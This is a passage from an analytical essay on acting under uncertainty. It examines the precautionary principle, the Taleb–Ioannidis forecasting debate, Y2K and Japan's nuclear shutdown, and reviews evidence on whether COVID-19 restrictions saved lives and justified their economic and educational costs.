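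The answer can change if the measure has risks of its own. If it would also cause an expected harm of 4, its total downside is 6 and the threshold rises to 12%. The measure is then a mistake at a probability of 10%.

Waiting can be better than acting if it brings information. If a perfect test will soon reveal whether the disaster is coming, a government that waits pays for the measure only one time in ten, but by then the measure may prevent less of the loss. With the numbers above, waiting is better than acting at once only if the delayed measure would still prevent more than 32% of the loss. That is plausible for a danger that develops over years. When infections double every three or four days, the harm from a short delay can outweigh the value of the information.

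A government that waits learns more only if someone collects data. Two researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, Rode and Fischbeck, argue that health services should have tested random samples of the population from the start, because policymakers could learn almost nothing about the risk from testing only people with symptoms. A government can also act first and collect data in the meantime, provided it is willing to stop if the data are reassuring.

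An irreversible loss strengthens the case for acting early, because waiting may remove the chance to act. It also makes averages less useful. The average of 7 in the table is useful to a government that will face many such choices and can make up in one round what it wasted in others, but nobody can make up for extinction. If humanity ran a 1% risk of extinction every decade, it would have a 90% chance of surviving a century but only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years. Measures can also do irreversible harm, for instance to children who never catch up on lost schooling.

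### Ioannidis against Taleb

Two groups of researchers argued over these complications during 2020. Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb (2020) called for cuts in travel while little was known about the virus. Their paper, *Systemic risk of pandemic via novel pathogens*, is dated 26 January, four days before WHO declared an international emergency. They wrote that cutting travel would have drawbacks, but that a society that repeatedly accepts a small risk of ruin will eventually be ruined. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader, is known for his books on rare, extreme events.

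John Ioannidis, the Stanford epidemiologist who later produced the low estimates of the infection fatality rate, was more worried about acting blindly. In the March essay he based his estimate on the *Diamond Princess*, a cruise ship whose passengers had all been tested. Seven of about 700 infected people had died. After adjustment for the younger American population, that implied a fatality rate of 0.125%, though he thought anything from 0.05% to 1% was reasonable given other uncertainties. At the low end the disease would be milder than seasonal flu, and locking down the world might be "totally irrational". He also calculated that about 10,000 Americans would die if the rate were 0.3% and 1% of the population caught the virus. That total depended heavily on the 1% assumption. If 60% had caught it, the same fatality rate would have meant nearly 600,000 deaths.

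That summer the two sides answered each other in papers for the *International Journal of Forecasting*. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, rely on a study of 72 past epidemics by Cirillo and Taleb (2020), *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, which found that pandemic deaths are "fat-tailed". For large numbers of deaths *x*,

P(deaths ≥ x) ≈ k × x^(−α)

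where *k* is a constant and α is below 1. If α were 0.5, pandemics at least ten times as deadly would be only about a third as likely. The average would then depend almost entirely on the very largest events, which are too rare for anyone to estimate it from past outbreaks.

Taleb and colleagues also argue that uncertainty is a reason to act, and exponential growth shows why. If an outbreak doubles ten times, one case becomes 1,024. If it is equally likely to double eight or twelve times, the average is 2,176, because two extra doublings add far more cases than two fewer remove. They therefore reject the idea that a government should delay a decision because it will know more later.

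In *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020) accept that governments may act on extreme forecasts until they have better data, and Ioannidis had supported strict measures in interviews in March 2020. They object to continuing the measures regardless of what better data show. They compare a long lockdown to fire insurance that costs more than the house, and argue that anyone who plans for the worst case of the virus should also consider the worst case of the measures. One projection suggested that long lockdowns could cause 1.4 million extra deaths from tuberculosis by 2025.

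They also say that the 72 epidemics are a biased sample, because chroniclers recorded the most notorious outbreaks and missed thousands of smaller ones. Taleb and colleagues reply that random subsets of the list give similar values of α. This reply is weak, because a subset of an incomplete list is also incomplete. But the argument depends on the largest outbreaks, and omitting small outbreaks would not greatly change the pattern among them.

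The two sides agreed on more than their tone suggests. Both favoured masks and early, targeted measures. Taleb and colleagues described lockdowns as a consequence of failing to quarantine travellers, useful for a short time but capable of lasting damage. The two sides mainly disagreed over whether better data should lead to looser precautions. Taleb and colleagues thought the tail would stay fat however much scientists learned. That is hard to accept for a virus already in circulation, because blood surveys narrowed the range of plausible fatality rates, which limits how many people that virus can kill unless it mutates.

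The death toll rules out some early estimates. By spring 2020 about 0.2% of all New Yorkers had died of COVID-19, so the fatality rate there could not have been 0.05% even if everyone had caught the virus. Ioannidis and colleagues say the 10,000 deaths were one of two extreme scenarios and never a forecast. But Gelman (2020) points out in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* that in April Ioannidis also estimated fewer than 40,000 American deaths that season. The count had reached 116,400 by 23 June and later passed a million.

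COVID-19 is a single event, so these errors do not prove that pandemics are fat-tailed. They also do not show that any particular lockdown was justified, because we cannot tell from the death toll how many more people would have died without that lockdown.

### When precaution forbids every option

The precautionary principle has mild and strict versions. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a mild one, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Taleb and colleagues take a stricter view of contagious, systemic dangers and demand "evidence of no harm".

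Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strict version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, because each carries some risk. People who believe the principle gives clear advice are usually looking at only one of the risks. A regulator who blocks a new drug until it is proved safe protects some patients from side effects but leaves others to die of the disease. In March 2020, nobody could show that letting the virus spread was harmless, or that a lockdown was. Ioannidis had mentioned financial crisis, civil strife and war as possible consequences of lockdown.

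Taleb and colleagues limit their demand for precaution to harms that multiply through a population. This rules out most everyday risks but not financial crises, which also spread. If a loss is called infinite, any measure with any chance of preventing it passes the decision rule, including two measures that contradict each other, so the rule cannot help governments choose between them. Sunstein accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes, under which governments take special care over the worst cases but still consider what the precautions cost and which new risks they create.

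### The preparedness paradox

Successful prevention can make a threat look as if it had never been serious. This preparedness paradox makes judgements made in hindsight unreliable. By late July 2020, COVID-19 had killed about 640,000 people worldwide. Taleb and colleagues complain that people who called this "only" 640,000 ignored the efforts made almost everywhere to contain the virus. *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* explains that a frightening forecast can also prevent what it predicts, because people who hear it become more careful.

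But people can also use the paradox to excuse any failed forecast. New York's governor warned that the state might need 140,000 hospital beds, but about 18,600 people were in hospital with the virus when demand for intensive care began to fall. The forecast may have been wrong, or the precautions may have worked. Outcomes after a government lifts its measures are more informative. In April 2020, researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital warned that reopening the state of Georgia could lead to more than 23,000 deaths within a month, but there were 896. Many Georgians probably stayed careful, but it is hard to explain such a large error by caution alone.

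The year-2000 computer bug is a harder case. Many programs stored years as two digits, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. By common estimates, governments and companies spent about $300 billion on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January. The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that much of the effort was unnecessary. Italy, Russia and South Korea had done far less than the United States and also had few problems.

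That comparison is better evidence than a quiet New Year, but it is not conclusive. Some of those countries relied less on computers, and all of them benefited when international suppliers repaired shared software. Some faults also got through, including one that made a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculate the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

Engineers could avoid the paradox by setting a computer's clock forward to see whether it failed. If a bank's ledger crashed in this test, *p* was close to 1 and the repair was clearly worthwhile. Checking every minor device regardless of what it did was much harder to justify. The programme as a whole could therefore have been right even if much of the spending was an over-reaction.

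### Japan's nuclear shutdown

In March 2011 a tsunami caused three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant to melt down. Within 14 months Japan had shut down all its reactors, and most stayed off for years. Utilities replaced the lost power mainly by burning imported fossil fuels, and electricity prices rose as much as 38% in some regions.

*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimated the effect on health by comparing regions, since electricity prices rose more in those that had depended more on nuclear power. Where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather. The paper estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 cities that contained 28% of the population. The accident itself had caused about 1,232 deaths, nearly all from the evacuation rather than radiation.

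The estimate may attribute too much to the shutdown, because fuel prices and a weaker yen also affected electricity bills. But it also leaves out deaths from air pollution from the extra fossil fuel. A more basic problem is comparing the estimate with the accident's 1,232 deaths, which the shutdown could not have prevented because it came afterwards. The shutdown's benefit was to reduce the risk of another accident.

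Under the decision rule, if another accident would also have killed about 1,232 people, even a certainty that the shutdown would prevent one would not have justified 1,280 deaths. The shutdown could be justified only if the next accident might have been far worse. If the chance of an accident over the four years was 2%, for example, the accident would have had to kill about 64,000 people, counting only deaths. An accident on that scale was not an absurd fear in 2011, when the head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission had drawn up a worst case in which the Tokyo area might have to evacuate. A parliamentary inquiry later found that the nuclear regulator had been too close to the industry, so officials had good reason to distrust earlier safety assurances. These facts support closing the reactors for inspection, but they give much less support to keeping nearly all of them closed for years, once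 inspectors could tell the more dangerous sites from the safer ones.

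## Did COVID-19 restrictions save lives?

The rule for acting under uncertainty depends on *e*, the share of the loss that a measure would prevent. For COVID-19 restrictions, estimates range from nearly all of the deaths to almost none. Governments issued orders when deaths were rising and frightened people were already staying at home, so the orders, the fear or both could have caused infections to fall. *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 transmission*, a rapid review of research from four countries, adds that governments combined measures in many ways and that researchers could not randomly assign people to most of them.

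The resulting errors can overstate or understate the effect of restrictions. A before-and-after comparison in one place overstates the order's effect because it includes the effect of what people were doing anyway. A comparison of strict and lenient countries can make strictness look useless or even harmful, because a government facing a worse outbreak has more reason to tighten its rules.

People who argue about whether "lockdowns worked" are also often answering different questions:

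- Did less contact between people save lives?
- Did legal orders reduce deaths by more than voluntary caution would have done?
- Did a lockdown, in the strict sense of a stay-at-home order, add much to milder restrictions such as closing schools and limiting gatherings?

The answers can differ, because contact can matter a great deal even if orders did little to change it.

### The Imperial College projection

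The best-known projection of the pandemic came from Imperial College London on 16 March 2020. *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020) adapted a simulation built for influenza. It used census and other data to place simulated individuals in households, schools and workplaces across Great Britain. In the model, about a third of infections happened at home, a third at school or work and a third in the wider community.

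A key input was the reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic grows while R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. The team started R at 2.4, based on the early outbreak in Wuhan, and used an infection fatality rate of 0.9%. In the model, 81% of people caught the virus if nothing slowed it. Multiplying 81% by 0.9% and by about 66 million people gives roughly 480,000 deaths. The full simulation, which handled age in more detail, gave 510,000 deaths, and 2.2 million for the United States.

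Ferguson and colleagues then added measures:

| Policy | Deaths in Great Britain | Peak demand for intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| No measures and no change in behaviour | 510,000 | over 30 times capacity |
| Mitigation: isolating the ill, quarantining their households, distancing for over-70s | about 250,000 | at least 8 times capacity |
| Suppression: isolation, household quarantine, distancing for everybody, closed schools and universities | 8,700 to 39,000 over two years | within capacity |

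Under suppression, distancing had to be in force for about three-quarters of the time until a vaccine arrived, because infections rebounded whenever it stopped.

The model included assumptions about how people would respond to the rules, such as half of households complying with quarantine. But it left out spontaneous responses to the epidemic itself, such as staying at home because a neighbour had died. Ferguson and colleagues called such changes "highly likely" and the scenario without them unlikely. The gap between 510,000 and the actual toll is therefore neither the number of lives that restrictions saved nor the size of a forecasting error. The United States counted more than a million deaths despite restrictions and vaccines, so 2.2 million without either was not an unreasonable estimate.

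### How transmission fell in spring 2020

*Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues, 2020), which Ferguson co-wrote, later used recorded deaths in 11 countries to estimate past infections. People who die of COVID-19 usually caught it about three weeks earlier, so daily deaths can be used to estimate earlier infections. By 4 May, R had fallen from about 3.8 to 0.66. The researchers then reran their model with R fixed at its starting value and concluded that the measures had averted 3.1 million deaths.

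According to *The coronavirus response*, the Belgian state reportedly used the study in a legal case to argue that its policy had saved 120,000 lives.

The figure of 3.1 million is too high as an estimate of the deaths governments prevented. The 11 countries had about 375 million people, so 3.1 million deaths is 0.8% of the population. With a fatality rate of about 1%, more than four-fifths of people would have had to catch the virus by early May. They would have had to carry on as normal while roughly one in 120 of those around them died. Flaxman and colleagues acknowledged that R would have fallen even without government action and called the scenario "illustrative only". They also noted an error in the other direction, because overwhelmed hospitals would have raised the fatality rate.

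*Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (Kuhbandner and Homburg, 2020), a published commentary on the study, correctly objects that R falls by itself as the virus runs out of people to infect. But this explains very little of the fall in spring 2020. By the study's own estimate, which agreed closely with a large antibody survey in Spain, at most about 4% of people had caught the virus by 4 May. That much immunity would have lowered R from 3.8 to about 3.65. Warmer weather may have helped a little, but most of the fall must have come from people meeting less or taking more care when they met. When people mixed more freely again that summer and autumn, infections surged.

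Treatment improved during 2020 and vaccines arrived at the end of the year, so someone who first caught the virus in late 2021 was much more likely to survive than someone who caught it in 2020. This is strong evidence that reduced contact saved a very large number of lives, even when it only delayed infection, but it doesn't show how much of the reduction in contact governments caused.

### Orders and voluntary caution

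*Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2020) used mobile phone records of visits to 2.25 million American businesses to separate the effect of shutdown orders from that of fear. It compared visits to businesses in the same commuting area but on opposite sides of a state or county border, where only one side had a shutdown order. People on both sides faced much the same outbreak and heard much the same news, so the difference in visits estimates the order's effect.

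Customer visits fell by about 60 percentage points in spring 2020, and legal orders explained only about 7 of those points. Customers began staying away before the orders, and they stayed away more where more people had died. When states lifted their orders, visits recovered only modestly. An update from the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, estimated the effect of stay-at-home orders in spring at 7.7% and the effect of policy in a later period at a similar 8.9%.

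Shop visits don't capture all contact, because people also infect each other in schools, offices and private homes. The border comparison also misses any effect that an order has on both sides of the border. If one state's order alarms people in the next state, the method counts their caution as voluntary.

Syverson still sees a case for lockdowns. In an article from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, he argues that people take precautions only until the inconvenience outweighs the benefit to themselves. They do not fully count the risk to others, so rules may be needed to require more caution than people would choose on their own, most obviously for young adults at low personal risk.

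Other research confirms that estimates depend on the method used. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) applied three methods to the same American data in *Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19*. The methods without a comparison group overstated the effect of government orders because they included the effect of changes people were making voluntarily at the same time.

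### The meta-analysis by Herby, Jonung and Hanke

The best-known case against the restrictions is *Were COVID-19 lockdowns worth it?*, a meta-analysis by the economists Herby, Jonung and Hanke (2024). It defines "lockdown" as any policy with at least one compulsory measure, even just a mask rule. Its search of 19,646 studies found 22 that compared deaths in places with different rules and gave results that could be converted to a common scale.

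Eight of the 22 studies in the meta-analysis used an Oxford University index of how strict restrictions were. The average European lockdown scored 76, and a policy of recommendations alone would have scored 44. The meta-analysis therefore estimates the effect of mandatory restrictions compared with recommendations, not compared with doing nothing. On average, the eight studies implied that lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths in spring 2020 by 3.2%. Combining estimates for separate measures gave a reduction of 10.7%. These two percentages correspond to 6,000 to 23,000 deaths avoided in Europe and 4,000 to 16,000 in the United States.

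An earlier working paper put the effect at 0.2%. Fox News and the *Daily Mail* publicised that figure widely, and the fact-checking site Science Feedback criticised the methods behind it. The later estimate is 16 times as large but still small.

Critics object most to the choice of studies. Excluding the Imperial models makes sense, because they assume away the voluntary caution that the meta-analysis is meant to separate out. Excluding studies of when governments locked down is harder to defend, because during exponential growth an order's timing may matter more than anything else about it. Herby and colleagues reply that such studies show the effect of a well-timed lockdown rather than an average one, but they adopted this exclusion in September 2021 and mistakenly left it out of their published protocol.

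Herby and colleagues gave more weight to studies with smaller margins of error, and three of the eight carry 75% of the weight, but this matters less than it might seem. One of the eight found that stricter rules increased deaths by 11.7%. Dropping it raises the weighted average reduction in deaths only to 4.8%, and a simple average of all eight is 8.9%.

The individual studies disagree far more than these averages suggest. In one of the eight, Hale, Angrist and Hale found that average daily deaths across 113 countries were 6 percentage points lower for each extra 10 points on the index. They concluded that government policies worked in every wave. On the meta-analysis's scale, their result is 16.9% fewer deaths, or about 38,000 fewer in Europe by the end of June 2020.

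Reverse causation is a problem for all of these studies. If governments tighten rules because an outbreak is getting worse, strict rules will appear alongside high death rates. Herby and colleagues answer that governments mostly copied their neighbours, and that no European country with more than 100,000 people had recorded more than one death per million when its rules became strict. This reduces the problem but does not remove it, because ministers could also see rising cases and the crowded hospitals in Italy.

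### What a stay-at-home order added

The Flaxman study attributed an 81% cut in transmission to lockdown, almost all of the fall it measured. But each of the 11 countries introduced its measures only days apart, usually with lockdown last, so the model could not separate their effects. R also fell below 1 in Sweden, which had no lockdown. The model could fit this result because it allowed for a separate local effect from the last measure in each country, whatever that measure was.

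Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19*, had more to work with. They studied 41 countries that adopted different measures at different times and in different orders. In their model, each measure multiplies R by a fixed factor:

R = R₀ × (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂) × …

where R₀ is the value before any measures and each *c* is the proportion by which one measure cuts transmission. They estimated these cuts:

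| Measure | Cut in R | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting gatherings to 10 people | 42% | 17% to 60% |
| Closing schools and universities | 38% | 16% to 54% |
| Closing most non-essential businesses | 27% | −3% to 49% |
| Closing only high-risk businesses, such as bars | 18% | −8% to 40% |
| Stay-at-home order, added to all the others | 13% | −5% to 31% |

R₀ averaged 3.3. Limiting gatherings to 10 people and closing schools, universities and most businesses would reduce R to 3.3 × 0.58 × 0.62 × 0.73, or about 0.87, so the epidemic would shrink even without a stay-at-home order. Adding one would lower R to about 0.75.

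That seemingly small difference could be useful. If each round of infection takes about five days, infections halve in roughly 24 days when R is 0.87 and in 12 days when it is 0.75, so a government could reopen schools much sooner at the lower R. But the range for the effect of stay-at-home orders includes zero, so they may not have reduced transmission further.

These estimates could also include the effects of voluntary caution. Closing schools, for example, may have worked partly by convincing parents that the danger was serious. Brauner and colleagues found that their results were stable when they tested for unrecorded influences, but they admit that this cannot provide certainty. The results also conflict with the meta-analysis, which estimated that limiting gatherings increased deaths by 5.9%. Herby and colleagues suggest that the rules moved people from parks into homes. That is possible,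 but the estimate rests on four studies. The disagreement is a reason to distrust precise figures for any single measure.

The effects also changed over time. Members of the same group studied Europe's second wave in *Understanding the effectiveness of government interventions against the resurgence of COVID-19* (Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues, 2021). Closures reduced transmission less than in the first wave, probably because schools and businesses had become safer and people were already more careful. Night curfews cut transmission by 13%.

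Infections in Britain may have peaked before lockdown. Wood (2020), in *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, estimated when people who died had caught the virus and found that fatal infections were already falling before the full lockdown on 24 March. Flaxman's model gave the same result once Wood relaxed its assumptions about R, and similar patterns appeared in the next two lockdowns. These findings matter for the UK Inquiry's estimate that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths, because that estimate depends on how much of the fall in infections the lockdown caused.

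Wood's result does not show that Britain could have done without restrictions. The government had asked people to avoid unnecessary contact on 16 March and had closed schools and pubs by the end of that week. The reconstruction also depends on the assumed time from infection to death, and an error of a few days could move the peak to after the lockdown began. Even if infections were already falling, the lockdown may have made them fall faster or kept people at home after their fear wore off.

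### Why comparisons between countries disagree

In *Epidemic outcomes following government responses to COVID-19* (2024), Eran Bendavid and Chirag Patel tested how far such results depend on researchers' choices. They used 99,736 models to analyse 16 types of government response in 181 countries and four outcomes, including excess deaths. In 42% of the models, outcomes improved after stricter measures. Of the 14 statistically strongest results, five favoured restrictions and nine went against them. In an article for the health news site STAT, they write that they had expected some policies, such as early stay-at-home orders, to be reliably useful.

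This is good evidence against the claim that international data clearly prove restrictions worked or failed, but much weaker evidence that restrictions had no effect. Running many models shows how sensitive the answer is to the analyst's choices, but it cannot remove a bias that the models share. For example, if governments tightened rules as outbreaks grew, useful measures could look harmful in thousands of models.

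*Why Similar Policies Resulted In Different COVID-19 Outcomes* (Lim, Xu and colleagues, 2023) offers another reason why strictness predicts deaths so poorly. Death rates varied more than a hundredfold between countries with similar policies. In the paper's model, people and governments respond to perceived risk, so contact falls when deaths rise and recovers when deaths fall. This feedback tends to hold R near 1 everywhere. A country that reacts when one person per million is dying each day may need about the same restrictions as a country that reacts at ten per million, but it will have a tenth of the deaths. Restrictions could therefore be effective in both countries even though strictness would not explain the difference in their death rates.

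Mader and Rüttenauer (2022), in *The Effects of Non-pharmaceutical Interventions on COVID-19 Mortality*, analysed 169 countries and found no substantial, consistent reduction in deaths from any of ten types of restriction. The same method did detect the effect of vaccines, so it was evidently capable of finding a large effect. However, the effect of vaccines is easier to detect because countries introduced them at more varied times than their first restrictions.

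A 2023 review for the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, was more favourable to restrictions. Murphy, Lim and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of social distancing measures and lockdowns for reducing transmission of COVID-19*, found that most studies credited combinations of measures with slowing or stopping transmission, and that stricter measures appeared to be the most effective. But almost all the studies were observational, and none covered a place where only one measure was in force. Because most of them have the same difficulty separating the effects of orders from those of voluntary behaviour, their agreement is weaker evidence that the orders worked.

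Research from 2025 has not resolved this. *Estimating the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions against COVID-19 transmission in the Netherlands* (Backer, Klinkenberg and colleagues, 2025) compared R in the Netherlands with the value expected without any measures, allowing for immunity, new variants and the season. This avoids comparing countries, but it doesn't separate the effects of individual restrictions from each other or from voluntary changes in behaviour. A British review from the same year, *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, could only summarise its findings in words because the studies differed so much and many models gave no numerical estimates with margins of error.

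### Sweden

Both sides cite Sweden. It banned gatherings of more than 50 people, moved older pupils and university students to remote teaching and asked people to work from home, but it kept shops, restaurants and schools for younger children open. If the same share of Swedes had died as in Imperial's no-measures scenario for Britain, about 80,000 would have died. By the end of June 2020, about 5,500 had. Wood found that fatal infections in Sweden started to fall only a day or two later than in the UK. Mild restrictions, advice and fear were evidently enough to bring infections down there in the first wave.

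Sweden's neighbours did much better at first. By the end of June, COVID-19 had killed more than 500 people per million in Sweden, about five times the Danish rate and roughly ten times the rates in Norway and Finland. Like Sweden, those countries did not impose general stay-at-home orders, but they closed schools and borders in mid-March. The comparison is therefore better evidence for early, moderate restrictions than for lockdown.

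The virus had probably also spread further in Sweden before anyone acted. Herby and colleagues point out that European regions with late winter school holidays had worse first waves, because skiers brought the virus home from the Alps. Stockholm's holiday fell at the end of February.

To make a fairer comparison, *The lockdown effect* combines data from countries that locked down into an artificial Sweden that matches the real one early in the outbreak. It estimates that a nine-week lockdown would have reduced deaths by 38%, or about 2,000. Herby and colleagues reject this method for COVID-19 because it needs a long period of data before the lockdown, and no such period existed. Another study of the same kind, *Assessing alternative indicators for Covid-19 policy evaluation, with a counterfactual for Sweden*, warns that relying on one indicator, such as recorded infections, can be quite misleading.

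From 2020 to 2022, Sweden's excess mortality was among the lowest in Europe and close to that of its neighbours, which had more of their excess deaths after they reopened. Critics of lockdowns treat this as vindication, but some frail people who died in 2020 would otherwise have died by 2022, which lowers Sweden's later figures. Sweden's ranking also depends on which earlier years are used to estimate expected deaths, because unusually few Swedes died in 2019. And Sweden tightened its rules in the winter of 2020–21, so its total reflects more than the policy of the first spring.

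Sweden had other advantages. *Explaining international differences in excess mortality due to Covid-19*, published in 2025, found that the rule of law and control of corruption robustly predicted a country's excess mortality, and Sweden does well on both. Peru had one of the strictest early lockdowns, but by December 2022 it had 946 excess deaths per 100,000 people, according to *Thinking politically about intersectoral action*. Sweden's record shows that a rich, well-governed country could avoid a very high death toll without a lockdown, but its approach might have failed elsewhere.

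### Australia

To keep the virus out, Australia closed its borders in March 2020, quarantined people who arrived and locked down cities when the virus got through. In early August that year, the state of Victoria was recording about 700 cases on its worst days. After Melbourne had been locked down for more than 110 days, the state had days with no new cases. Voluntary caution is unlikely to bring cases that low, because people relax as cases fall.

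*Thinking politically about intersectoral action* gives these cumulative excess deaths per 100,000 people:

| | December 2020 | December 2021 | December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 4 | 9 | 66 |
| Belgium | 158 | 254 | 309 |

Most of Australia's excess deaths came in 2022, after it had vaccinated most adults and reopened. The Imperial team had warned that successful suppression would lead to a larger epidemic later if restrictions ended before a vaccine arrived. Australia kept restrictions in place until it had one. The UK and the United States both had more than 250 excess deaths per 100,000 people by the end of 2022. At that rate, Australia would have had at least 48,000 more excess deaths than it did.

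Policy cannot be credited with all of those 48,000 lives, and lockdowns can be credited with fewer than policy as a whole. As an island, Australia could close its borders while it had few cases, an option Belgium did not have in March 2020. Border closures, quarantine and contact tracing also helped keep infections down between lockdowns.

Less contact saved lives on a large scale, and this is the only one of the three questions that the evidence firmly answers. Legal orders probably added to the effect of voluntary caution, but how much they added during the first wave in Europe and the United States is uncertain, and many estimates are small. Where schools and businesses had already closed, a stay-at-home order probably added little on average. The case for such orders is stronger where a government could eliminate the virus and keep it out until people had been vaccinated.

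## Were the restrictions worth their costs?

Many people kept their distance voluntarily, so legal orders account for only part of the lives saved and the damage done. A restaurant loses the same money whether its customers stay away out of fear or because the government tells them to. Many cost-benefit studies overlooked voluntary distancing when estimating the benefits of the orders, the costs or both. They also assigned very different monetary values to a life.

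### Pricing a life

Sunstein's second column is based on the value of a statistical life that American regulators use, about $10 million per death. Economists derive this figure mainly from studies of the extra pay that workers want for dangerous jobs. The Regulatory Review's *COVID-19 and Uncertainties in the Value Per Statistical Life* points out that these studies generally leave out children, the elderly and people outside the labour force. Most people who died of COVID-19 were over 65, and nobody knows the right figure for them with much confidence.

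The main alternative gives every *year* of life the same value:

value of a life-year = value of a statistical life ÷ years the average adult has left

benefit = lives saved × years each person would have had left × value of a life-year

Suppose a life is worth $10 million and the average worker has 40 years left. Each year is then worth $250,000, and saving an 80-year-old with nine years left is worth $2.25 million. (Real calculations usually count distant years for less, which narrows the gap.)

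Robinson, Sullivan and Shogren (2020), in *Do the Benefits of COVID-19 Policies Exceed the Costs?*, tested how much this choice matters. They took the epidemic forecast from Thunström, Newbold and colleagues, in *The Benefits and Costs of Using Social Distancing to Flatten the Curve*, in which distancing saves 1.24 million American lives and costs $7.2 trillion, and changed only the price of a life:

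| Pricing method | Benefit | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| Every life has the same value | $13.16 trillion | +$5.96 trillion |
| Value peaks in middle age | $10.30 trillion | +$3.10 trillion |
| Every life-year has the same value | $5.54 trillion | −$1.66 trillion |

The same policy is well worth its costs in the top row but not in the bottom one. Neither method is clearly right. Pricing lives equally gives a person with six months to live the same weight as a child. Pricing years equally assumes that someone with five years left values each year no more than someone with fifty does, which many old people would dispute.

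### What would have happened without orders

*Does Social Distancing Matter?* (Greenstone and Nigam, 2020) estimated the benefit of distancing at $8 trillion by comparing it with Imperial's no-policy scenario. Of the 1.7 million lives saved in this estimate, 630,000 were saved by keeping intensive care units from being overwhelmed, and about 90% of the monetary benefit went to people aged 50 or over. Thunström and colleagues also estimated the costs, which Greenstone and Nigam did not, and still found a large net benefit. But both papers valued all distancing, including what people would have done without being told to.

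*Stay at Home, Protect the National Health Service, Save Lives* (Miles, Stedman and Heald, 2020) is the best-known British study unfavourable to lockdown. It counted each life saved as ten quality-adjusted life-years, which give a year of poor health less weight than a year of good health. It valued each of these years at £30,000, a threshold that NICE, the health service's advisory body, uses to decide which treatments are worth buying. That made each life saved worth £300,000. In the case most favourable to lockdown, the 440,000 lives saved were worth £132 billion, less than the lowest estimate of lost output, about £200 billion.

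This result depends partly on the price put on a year of good health. The British Treasury's guidance at the time used £60,000, and at that price 440,000 lives would be worth £264 billion, more than the lockdown cost. But if the lockdown saved only 20,000 lives, each cost £10 million, which neither British price would justify. The benefit therefore depends more on the number of lives saved, which varies by a factor of 22 here, than on the price, which varies by a factor of two.

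The cost estimates have the same problem. According to VoxEU, Miles and colleagues counted the fall in GDP as the only cost of lockdown and attributed all of it to the policy. Asger Andersen and colleagues (2020) used bank records to compare Denmark, which shut much of its economy in March 2020, with Sweden, which did not. Spending fell by 29% in Denmark and 25% in Sweden, so the shutdown explained only about a seventh of the Danish fall. If orders caused the same share of Britain's £200 billion loss, they cost about £29 billion. To be worth that, they would have had to save about 97,000 lives at NICE's valuation, or 48,000 at the Treasury's. Britain's lockdown was longer and stricter than Denmark's, so orders probably caused a larger share of its loss. Still, a study that attributes the lives saved to voluntary caution cannot fairly attribute the whole recession to lockdown.

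Kent (2020), in *Counting the costs of COVID-19*, found that the British study also omitted the value of waiting for better treatments. This point gained support in June 2020, when researchers at Oxford announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third.

GDP also leaves out the loss of freedom, which the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks was probably large. The Canadian economist Douglas Allen (2021) tried to include it by supposing that people would have given up two months of life to avoid a year of restrictions. For 38 million Canadians, that comes to 6.3 million years, equal to 630,000 lives with ten years left in each. The restrictions could not plausibly have saved that many Canadian lives. But the result depends entirely on the two-month figure, which came from a thought experiment. The time people would have given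 up might have ranged from none, among those who wanted stricter restrictions, to more than two months, among those who hated the restrictions.

### Schools, work and isolation

Lost schooling is the best-measured harm outside the economy. Bastian Betthäuser and colleagues (2023) pooled 42 studies from 15 countries and found that pupils had missed about 35% of a normal school year's progress. Poorer children lost more, and pupils had made up little of the lost progress by May 2022.

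School closures caused much of the learning loss, though not all. Dan Goldhaber, Thomas Kane and colleagues (2022) examined test scores from 2.1 million American pupils. Pupils lost about 22 weeks of mathematics learning in high-poverty schools that taught remotely for most of 2020–21, and seven to ten weeks in schools that stayed open almost all of that year. The difference is a reasonable estimate of how far the long closures set poor children back. The remaining seven to ten weeks reflect the closures of spring 2020, when nearly every American school shut, as well as illness and disruption at home.

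Test scores have recovered slowly. In spring 2024 the average American pupil was still nearly half a grade behind the 2019 level in both reading and mathematics, according to the Education Recovery Scorecard, a project at Harvard and Stanford. In England, the share of 11-year-olds reaching the expected standard in reading, writing and mathematics fell from 65% in 2019 to 59% in 2022. By 2025 it had risen to 62%, reversing about half of the drop.

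In Sweden, a study of reading tests found no learning loss in the youngest classes, which had stayed open. But the mathematics scores of Swedish 15-year-olds in PISA, the international school survey, fell by 21 points between 2018 and 2022, compared with an average fall of 15 points in developed countries. School closures cannot explain most of Sweden's fall, because the country kept its lower secondary schools mostly open.

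British output fell by about 10% in 2020, while output in Denmark and Sweden fell by about 2%. Denmark had acted early and reopened early. A government that controls an outbreak quickly may therefore save both lives and output, so treating the two as a simple trade-off can mislead.

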